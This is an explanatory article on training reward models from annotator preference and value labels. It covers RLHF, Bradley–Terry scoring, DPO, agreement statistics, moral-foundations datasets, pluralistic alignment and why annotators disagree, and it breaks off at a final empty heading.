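# Value Labels and Annotator Disagreement as Training Data for Reward Models

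## What are value labels, preference labels and reward models?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on judgements from annotators, people who compare, rate or categorise text for a dataset, and then use its scores to train a language model. Annotators often judge the same text differently, especially when it touches on morals or politics, so a developer who wants one number per response must decide how to handle the disagreement. Developers can ask annotators to name the values that a response expresses, such as fairness or loyalty, and can keep each annotator's answer instead of merging the answers into one.

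### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose a user writes that his closest friend at work has been padding his expense claims, and asks whether to report him. Response A advises the user to stand by the friend and talk to him in private. Response B advises telling the manager, because honest colleagues bear the cost of the false claims. People can choose between these two answers even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a main reason this method (RLHF) works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

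Developers start with a language model that has been trained to predict text and then trained on examples of questions and answers. The model produces pairs of responses, and an annotator marks the better response in each pair. This mark is called a preference label. If several annotators judge the same pair, developers combine their labels into one training label, using a rule such as majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this aggregation as a separate step, but Lambert's three-step outline of RLHF does not.

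Developers then build the reward model, usually by copying the question-answering model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. They adjust the network until its numbers fit the annotators' choices. In the last stage, the language model itself, now called the policy, writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for moving far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

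In this basic process, no annotator judges the responses that the policy writes in the last stage. The policy receives human judgement only through the reward model's scores, so training cannot restore a distinction that the labels or the aggregation rule left out.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method in which developers automatically check answers to maths problems and similar tasks and reward the correct ones. Many teams also use a language model instead of human annotators to compare responses. Neither change settles the question about the friend's expenses, because it has no answer key and a language model would still need a standard for judging the responses.

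### The Bradley–Terry formula

To fit scores to choices, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. A score of 1.5 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another.

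Training uses the same formula. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose, and training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. If the annotator chose A, to which the model gave 73%, the loss is 0.31 and the scores need little correction. If the annotator chose B, to which the model gave only 27%, the loss is 1.31 and training pulls the two scores towards each other. Bradley–Terry treats each choice as a noisy measurement of an underlying strength, so when annotators split evenly over a pair, training pushes its scores together, whatever the reasons for the split.

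### Direct preference optimisation

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They began with the objective of the last stage, high reward minus the drift penalty, and solved it on paper. In the solution, the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. Rearranging that equation gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

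r(A) = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here p(A) is the policy's probability of writing response A, p₀(A) is the starting model's probability of writing it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term takes a lot of computation to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two rewards. The formula for the annotator's choice then contains only β and the probabilities from the policy and the starting model, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. This corresponds to a 53% chance that an annotator prefers A.

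In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat the usual reinforcement learning method at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO drops the last two of Coyne's four steps, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but keeps annotation and aggregation, so a developer who uses it still has to decide what to do when annotators disagree.

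### Preferences, ratings and value labels

A preference label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Annotators can also mark how much better it is. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but the developers reduced the ratings to a simple choice between the two responses before training the reward model.

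A rating scores one response by itself, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Researchers disagree about which format captures people's views better. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that comparisons favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers and that ratings preserve finer differences between people. But Aroyo and Welty (2015) observed in *Truth Is a Lie* that people are particularly bad at using a scale such as high, medium and low uniformly. A one-point gap between two annotators may come from how they use the scale, a problem that direct comparison avoids.

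A value label records whether an annotator thinks a text expresses, supports or violates a named value. For the expenses question, annotators might easily agree that response A appeals to loyalty and response B to fairness, but a developer could not work out from those labels which response to reward. An annotator who puts friendship first will prefer A, and one who thinks a cheat has no claim on loyalty will prefer B, even though both gave the same value labels. Adding that loyalty is good would not be enough either, because a response that advised the user to help his friend forge receipts would also appeal to loyalty.

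A value label describes a response, while a preference label or a rating evaluates it. To turn value labels into a reward, somebody has to decide how much a value such as loyalty should count, in which situations, and relative to what other considerations.

The word "value" is also confusing in this literature. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics. Papers on RLHF use both this sense and the ethical one, without always specifying which.

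### Measuring agreement

Before they train on a set of labels, researchers usually check how far the annotators agree. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who tick boxes at random will also agree some of the time. Aroyo and Welty describe inter-annotator agreement as roughly the probability that two people give the same label, with an adjustment for chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard coefficient for two annotators, makes the adjustment as follows:

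kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 responses and mark whether each one appeals to loyalty. Both answer yes for 20 responses and no for 60. The first annotator alone answers yes for 10, and the second alone answers yes for the other 10. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator answers yes 30% of the time, so by chance they would both answer yes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both answer no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

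Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two annotators each answer yes for only 10 of 100 responses, and never for the same ones, they still agree on the 80 responses where both answer no. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and ordered scales.

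The meaning of a low agreement coefficient depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators stand in for the system's designers or judge a matter of fact. When annotators represent a population, we shouldn't necessarily expect them to agree, and a low coefficient may accurately reflect a divided public.

### From error to information

For decades, most people who built datasets assumed that each item had one right label, and they blamed low agreement on vague instructions or careless annotators. Aroyo and Welty disputed that assumption in 2015 with examples from medical text, in which annotators marked the relation between two terms in a sentence. When a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats". Another sentence reported that people used DDT against the insects that carry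 typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, and annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". Their disagreement reflected the sentence itself, which hints at a relation without stating it.

Aroyo and Welty therefore kept a count of how many annotators chose each answer. Dividing these counts by the total gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for "treats" and 0.4 for "prevents", and developers can train a model on those shares instead of a single winning answer. Aroyo and Welty also found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because they forced annotators to make choices they may not have thought valid.

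They did not treat all disagreement as meaningful, though. They considered an annotator low-quality if that person consistently differed from the crowd and generally agreed with nobody else. Their evidence also concerns sentences that people read in more than one way. Two people can understand the expenses question identically and still differ about what the user should do, so disagreement over values needs separate evidence.

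In 2022 Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" to distinguish legitimate disagreement from errors such as a misclick or a misread instruction. Xu, Plank and colleagues trace how researchers moved from treating this variation as noise to treating it as signal, and they want to go further and preserve it for its own sake. Annotation practice has been slower to change. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation practices treat human disagreement as technical noise.

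### Pluralistic alignment

If developers keep the disagreement, they have to decide what the trained model should do with it. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment aims to do this for people whose values differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training implicitly fits a model to an average preference, and they define three forms pluralism in a model could take.

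An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. In the example of the friend's expenses, the model would give the case for a private talk and the case for telling the manager. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance by presenting a fringe view beside a well-supported one. Earlier work combined the outputs of several community-specific models, using another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use RLHF to train one small model to present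 the range by itself.

Steerable pluralism means that the model answers faithfully from a perspective that a user or developer specifies. A model instructed to put loyalty first would advise the private talk, while one instructed to follow the company's code of conduct might advise a report. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, including reward models fitted to one user or group. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce the people they are meant to represent to stereotypes. Developers must also decide which perspectives to refuse.

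In the distributional form, the model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If 60% of that population would report the friend, about 60 in 100 fresh runs should advise reporting. This suits researchers who want to pilot a survey or simulate a public, but it is a poor fit for uses where the model's behaviour has to be predictable. The model would also often give harmful opinions that are common in the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the reference population should be for a general assistant, but they do not settle the question.

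Each aim needs different data. To cover the reasonable answers, developers need to know which answers people accept, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that datasets of human values can help test this coverage. For steering, they suggest value-specific reward models, which need labels that connect a response to that value. To match a population, developers need the share of people behind each answer, which a majority vote discards.

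## How is text labelled with moral and value categories?

Labelling the values in a text requires a list of values to choose from. Most researchers borrow the list from psychology, often from Moral Foundations Theory. This theory holds that people's moral judgements come from a few intuitive concerns, usually five, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Loyalty here means putting one's own group first, and purity covers both the body and the sacred.

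### Moral foundations in tweets

In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues describe a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. At least three trained undergraduate annotators marked which of the ten virtues and vices were present in each tweet, or marked it as non-moral. A tweet could have several labels.

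Hoover and colleagues kept virtues and vices apart because a person who condemns harm isn't necessarily calling for care. The vice labels are easy to misread because they record that a text is concerned with a wrong, whether or not it commits one. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) print two tweets labelled "harm" from *MFTCXplain*, a later dataset with the same ten categories. One says that nobody should suffer for being different, and the other tells supporters of gun control to go and hurt themselves. *MFTCXplain* also has a hate speech label, which separates the two tweets. A developer who used only the moral labels and penalised every response labelled "harm" would penalise the plea along with the abuse.

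Moral language is rare even on heated topics, so Hoover and colleagues oversampled tweets likely to contain it. For each topic, they used software to score how closely every tweet matched each of the ten categories, took the 500 highest-scoring tweets per category, and added 500 others. The corpus therefore can't be used to estimate how common loyalty or purity is on Twitter, and it probably underrepresents tweets that express a value in unusual words. Label frequencies also vary widely by topic. About 14% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets were labelled "degradation", compared with about 2% of the tweets about All Lives Matter.

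The corpus keeps each annotator's own labels, along with questionnaire answers about their politics and moral views. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators, while Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) count 23 in their reanalysis, *Learning Moral Diversity*. Of the 13, ten described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much they valued each moral category, they averaged 3.67 for care, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. So the people who decided whether a tweet appealed to purity mostly did not think purity was very important. This doesn't show that they labelled it badly, but other researchers can use the questionnaires to check.

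How well these annotators agreed depends on the coefficient used. Hoover and colleagues found low values of Fleiss' kappa, which they attributed to the rarity of moral content. They also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, by which agreement looks reasonably high. For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1. The two annotators in the earlier example, who never answered yes for the same response, had a kappa of −0.11 but have an adjusted kappa of 0.60. A developer who wants to reward or penalise a value needs annotators to agree on where it is present, and the adjusted kappa can be high even when they don't. Ren and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha and found low to moderate agreement, which was noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for the other two foundations.

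Ren and colleagues also found that the average annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets, and that some groups of annotators had never read the same tweet. If those groups use the loyalty label at different rates, it's hard to tell whether the difference comes from the annotators or the tweets. Keeping everyone's labels is of limited use unless enough people have labelled the same texts.

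### Variations on the scheme

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, from 2022, contains 16,123 comments from 12 forums, again with at least three trained annotators for each. It uses a revised version of the theory that splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. Two people who both demand fair pay may want opposite things, and the older label would hide this. The corpus also adds a category called "thin morality" for comments that call something right or wrong without appealing to any particular foundation. Annotators also rated their confidence in their labels, which helps to distinguish an annotator who was guessing from one who was sure but disagreed with the others.

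Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, applied the original ten categories to 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. They argue that an English corpus transfers poorly because Chinese writers often express moral feeling indirectly, and Weibo's strict moderation makes them even more careful. In any language, the moral concern behind a post can also depend on who wrote it, which annotators usually don't know. In an example from the coding manual, a post calls the current state of abortion "reprehensible", which is clearly a moral judgment. The concern is probably fairness to women if a secular liberal wrote it, or purity if a conservative Christian did. The manual therefore trains annotators to rely mainly on what the text states outright.

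Trager and colleagues had annotators read 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. For each moral tweet, the annotators chose one to three categories, ranked them by prominence and highlighted the words that led to each choice. The highlights let readers check the labels, but the rankings are less reliable. According to the Weibo manual, annotators in earlier tests mostly agreed on whether a text was moral but were less consistent about which foundation dominated.

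Each of the five annotators also filled in a long survey on politics, religion, personality, income and moral views. However, Portuguese had two annotators and the other languages had one each, so even detailed survey answers cannot show whether a pattern in the Persian labels, for example, comes from the language or from the annotator.

A list of values also leaves out what a writer uses them for. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the value in a German text, the demand it supports, and the people involved, including who makes the demand and who would benefit. In "we should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering", the value is care and the demand is to stop eating meat. Becker and colleagues also separate these appeals from neutral mentions, such as a report that researchers collected data on child poverty. Neutral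 mentions outnumbered appeals across all seven genres they studied, from court reports to parliamentary debates. The difference is important for a reward model because a response that explains what loyalty is should not get the same credit, or blame, as one that tells the user to be loyal.

### Basic values, norms and duties

Moral foundations leave out much of what people care about, such as success or a safe income. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, used a longer list, based mainly on the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals in life. His list includes achievement, power and security alongside benevolence. Their dataset contains 9,324 arguments from religious texts, political discussions, newspaper editorials and other sources, and three crowdworkers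 labelled each argument for 54 values.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which uses 5,270 of these arguments, reports that the crowdworkers answered a yes-or-no question about each value and had to choose one to five values per argument. Unlike the tweet annotators, they could not answer that an argument rested on no value. The most common category was benevolence in the sense of caring, with 3,613 annotations. The next two, personal security (3,055) and achievement (2,948), are not moral foundations.

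Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, started from about 104,000 everyday situations instead of a list. The situations came from sources such as advice columns and online forums. Crowdworkers wrote about 292,000 short rules of thumb about them, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers then labelled the rules by, among other things, whether the behaviour was good or bad, which moral foundations were involved, and how many people would probably agree. The last label is one worker's guess about what other people think, not a measure of actual disagreement, and a worker who lives among like-minded people may guess wrong.

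*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), by Sorensen and colleagues, introduced ValuePrism, a dataset that links about 31,000 situations written by people to 218,000 values, rights and duties. It records whether each value, right or duty supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. The language model GPT-4 generated the labels, and human annotators judged them to be of high quality 91% of the time. The researchers used the data to train Kaleido, a model that produces such labels for new situations.

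The 91% measures whether people accept what a model proposes, which is an easier test than whether they would have proposed it themselves. Trager and colleagues ran a harder test, in which GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 had to reproduce annotators' moral labels for tweets. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed and false labels and reach 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. Both models are now old, and in three of the four languages their output was compared with only one person's labels. Even so, annotators who accept a label might also have accepted others.

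| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Categories | How many may apply | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | Which moral concerns a tweet expresses | Ten virtues and vices, or non-moral | Several | Each annotator's labels and profile |
| Reddit corpus | Which moral concerns a comment expresses | Revised foundations, thin morality, non-moral | Several | Each annotator's labels and confidence |
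| Weibo corpus | Which moral concerns a post expresses | Ten virtues and vices, or non-moral | Several, later cut to the most significant | Majority labels |
| MFTCXplain | Which concerns, in what order, and in which words | Ten virtues and vices, or non-moral | One to three | Ranked labels, highlighted words, profiles |
| ValueEval | Which values lie behind an argument | 54 values | One to five | Labels from three crowdworkers |
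| Social Chemistry 101 | Which rule applies to a situation, and what kind of rule it is | Free text, then fixed attributes | Several rules | The rules and their attributes |
| ValuePrism | Whether a model's proposed labels are good | Values, rights and duties in free text | Several | Labels marked as supporting, opposing or either |

### One response under three schemes

Suppose the user who asked about his friend's expenses gets this reply: "He's your friend, so don't go to the manager yet. Talk to him in private and give him a chance to pay the money back."

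An annotator using moral foundations would almost certainly choose loyalty. Some annotators would add care, because the reply is gentle with the friend, or fairness, because the friend should repay what he took. The labels would not record whom the loyalty is to. The company is also a group the user belongs to, so a reply that told him to report the friend for the company's sake could get the same loyalty label.

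With the ValueEval list, an annotator would probably choose a value under "benevolence: dependability", which covers being a reliable friend, and perhaps one under "conformity: rules" for the repayment. These labels identify the friendship more clearly. The annotator could also label a selfish reason, such as a warning that the user might lose his own job, which has no obvious place among the moral foundations. But like the first scheme, the list covers only the values that the reply appeals to.

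ValuePrism labels the action that a reply recommends, which here is holding off on reporting a friend who pads his expenses. Friendship would support this action, while a duty of honesty towards the employer and the company's right to its own money would oppose it. The reply mentions neither the duty nor the right, and the labels are useful for judging whether advice has overlooked something like this. But they don't take wording into account, so a kind version of the reply and a threatening one would get identical labels if they recommended the same action.

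None of these labels preserves the word "yet", which leaves open the possibility of a later report to the manager. A Social Chemistry rule could preserve it, for instance "you should talk to a friend before you report him". But because every case has its own sentence, a developer can't count how often a value appears without first grouping similar rules.

### Instructions and agreement

Two teams can use the same categories and get very different levels of agreement, depending on what they ask annotators to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for the annotators' own views and treat the dataset as a kind of survey, which is useful for learning what different people consider hateful. In prescriptive annotation, they write down one standard and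 ask everybody to apply it, which suits a company that has to enforce a content policy.

Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive labelling by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and reached 0.78 using detailed guidelines. A control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group but given only a short definition of hate speech. Its kappa was 0.15, and the tweets its members disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the descriptive group disagreed about.

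Judging by the control group, researchers who ask whether a response violates fairness, and supply a one-line definition, are probably collecting personal opinions, even if they meant to collect judgments based on a shared standard. The experiment covered only one yes-or-no question about hate speech, and equally effective guidelines may be harder to write for loyalty or purity. The kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators can follow a shared standard, but not that the standard is a good one.

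In a prescriptive project, disagreement suggests that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive project, researchers can't easily distinguish real differences of opinion from carelessness, since there is no right answer to compare the labels with. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be reasonable, but they object to not choosing between them, because the resulting data neither captures people's different beliefs properly nor reflects one belief consistently.

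Even a prescriptive dataset usually doesn't show why a text got its label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing the guideline with the label. If two annotators disagreed about whether a response violated fairness, the record would show whether they had applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

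The moral foundations corpora fall somewhere between the two approaches. Hoover and colleagues trained their annotators repeatedly, and early on the annotators discussed disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But the researchers also told them to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement. The Weibo manual warns against "fabricating agreement". Its reasoning is that if trained annotators can't agree that a text expresses purity, the text's link to purity may be weak or nonexistent, and training them until they agree conceals this.

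Cao and colleagues did not follow that advice very closely. They discussed the posts on which annotators disagreed until they reached a consensus. They also report using a majority vote, and they kept only the most significant labels for each post, although their manual recommends recording every foundation as present or absent. Their kappa ranges from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. If they calculated it after the discussions, it partly measures how well the discussions worked.

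Discussion can also be useful. When the two Portuguese annotators of *MFTCXplain* discussed their differences, they cleared up some misunderstandings of the task, and their agreement rose. In the Moralization Corpus, two annotators independently decided whether each passage was a moral appeal (kappa 0.71), and an expert settled their disagreements. For the values, one annotator labelled each passage and another reviewed and corrected the labels, because fully independent labelling would have taken too long. Review saves effort and catches mistakes, but a reviewer who can see the first answer is likely to accept some labels they would not have chosen. Researchers need to save the labels from before discussion or review to tell whether it removed mistakes or real differences of opinion.

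### Preference data that keeps the annotator

Developers also need to know which responses people prefer, and some preference datasets now include enough information about annotators to study how preferences differ between groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for one such dataset, PRISM. Participants first answered a survey about their background and how they wanted a language model to behave. They then held live conversations with a selection of 21 models, sometimes about values or controversial topics, and rated the competing responses from 1 to 100. An identifier links each person's ratings to their survey answers, so a researcher can check, for example, whether older participants gave certain kinds of answers lower scores. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom rated the same responses, and a difference between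 groups' ratings may come from what they chose to ask about.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and collected many ratings for each conversation. Their annotators judged whether a response was unsafe rather than choosing between two responses. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, a pool of annotators in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with around 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset records annotators' gender, age group and ethnicity. With this many ratings, researchers can estimate how a group is divided over one text, which they can't do with three ratings. The drawback is that the dataset covers few texts. Röttger and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which 641 people rated only 15 examples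 for toxicity.

Both designs can record disagreement only about the responses that people see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 current language models. The people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' responses.

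This is a problem for the usual way of collecting preference labels. If every model answers the expenses question by recommending a private talk, followed by a report if the friend carries on, then someone who would never inform on a friend and someone who would report him the same day must both choose between versions of an answer that neither would give. They may choose by tone or length, and their labels may well agree despite their different values. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two broad dimensions of cultural values and found that standard ways of collecting candidate responses did not capture the range of people's preferences. Adding annotators from more countries would not solve the problem by itself, because they would choose from the same narrow set of answers.

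Their remedy was to prompt a model to write a set of responses that express different values. In their experiments, training methods learned people's varied preferences significantly better from such sets. They then used the approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. The approach is also limited, because somebody must decide how the responses should differ, and annotators still can't choose an answer that nobody thought to include.

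## Why do annotators disagree, and how much of it is error?

When two annotators disagree about a pair of responses, one of them may have misread the task or misclicked, or they may want different things. Treating every disagreement as error discards real preferences, but developers still need to identify the errors to avoid training the reward model on them.

### Diverging preferences in two datasets

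*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed look at ordinary preference data. It released the individual labels of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only with merged labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and marked a significant preference, a slight preference, or a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the usual version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

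Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. This was the case for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so two opposite significant preferences count 16 times as much as a tie against a slight preference.

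A rate of 39% does not necessarily mean the public is deeply divided, because one dissenter out of four is enough to make a pair diverge. Suppose that on every pair one person in ten would choose the less popular response. Then the chance that four annotators all agree is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%, so 34% of pairs would show a disagreement before any filter for strength. The result would be the same if everyone had identical preferences but pressed the wrong button one time in ten.

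### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
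|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
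| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answers in 356 words and the other in 53. Format and underspecified requests are also common causes. When a user writes only "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduces itself as a database and the other displays a command prompt, and either could be what the user wanted.

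Disagreements that might involve values appear mostly in MultiPref. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response answers the request while the other rejects it. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train harmless models, which probably explains much of the difference between MultiPref and the other datasets. The amount of moral disagreement in a preference dataset depends heavily on which prompts its makers included.

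By a rough calculation, safety and refusal causes affect at most 41% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 16% of all pairs. This assumes that the percentages are shares of the diverging pairs and that these causes never overlap. The same calculation gives about 1% for HelpSteer2. Even these figures are generous estimates of disagreement about values, since two annotators who prefer different refusals may differ only about tone. A developer who kept all the disagreement in HelpSteer2 to represent people's values would mostly be representing their views on length and headings.

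Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. They also found that standard reward models score divided pairs much as they score pairs on which people agree, so the distinction matters for training. But their method could not count annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and because one response in most pairs is longer, they could nearly always use length as an explanation. They agreed moderately with each other on the causes (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Their list of causes has no category for a misclick or a skipped paragraph. Its "Errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses, and it covers both the annotator who overlooked an invented fact and the one who noticed it and didn't much mind.

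### Disagreement about harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around contested judgements. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harm, which produced 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children across borders. Participants placed everything in between according to their own values, an approach Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. They rated only the users' requests, so the dataset does not show which responses they would have preferred.

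To get enough borderline cases, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, drawing 64% of its selection from the three middle levels. Participants disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Because of this selection, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about harm in general, but it is useful for studying what the disagreement consists of.

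Li and colleagues described each prompt by the harmful actions and effects it might involve and by the values, rights and duties at stake, which they took from Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism. They described each participant by ten demographic variables and 21 psychological measures, including questionnaires on moral foundations and Schwartz's values. They estimated how much of the variance in the ratings each set of features could explain.

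Prompt features explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings, and themes such as child harm and self-harm raised ratings the most. Annotator traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. The weight people gave to particular harms also varied slightly with their traits. For example, the weight given to child harm varied with politics and ethnicity.

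The 2.3% is a share of the total variance, which includes the difference between a harmless prompt and a terrible one. A person's education can't explain why the same person rates one prompt at 5 and another at 95, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest of the disagreement is noise. Li and colleagues also make this point. If differences between prompts accounted for half of the total variance, for example, traits and their combinations would explain about 14% of what remained. Most of the disagreement would still be unexplained, and it could come from carelessness or from personal views that no questionnaire captured.

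A second experiment gives some evidence that personal views explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If people had differed only through random slips, their own ratings would have been a worse guide than the less noisy group average. So some of the differences between people carry over from one prompt to the next. Part of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, though, because someone who rates everything 15 points higher than others is easy to predict but may not hold different values.

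### Do people give the same answer twice?

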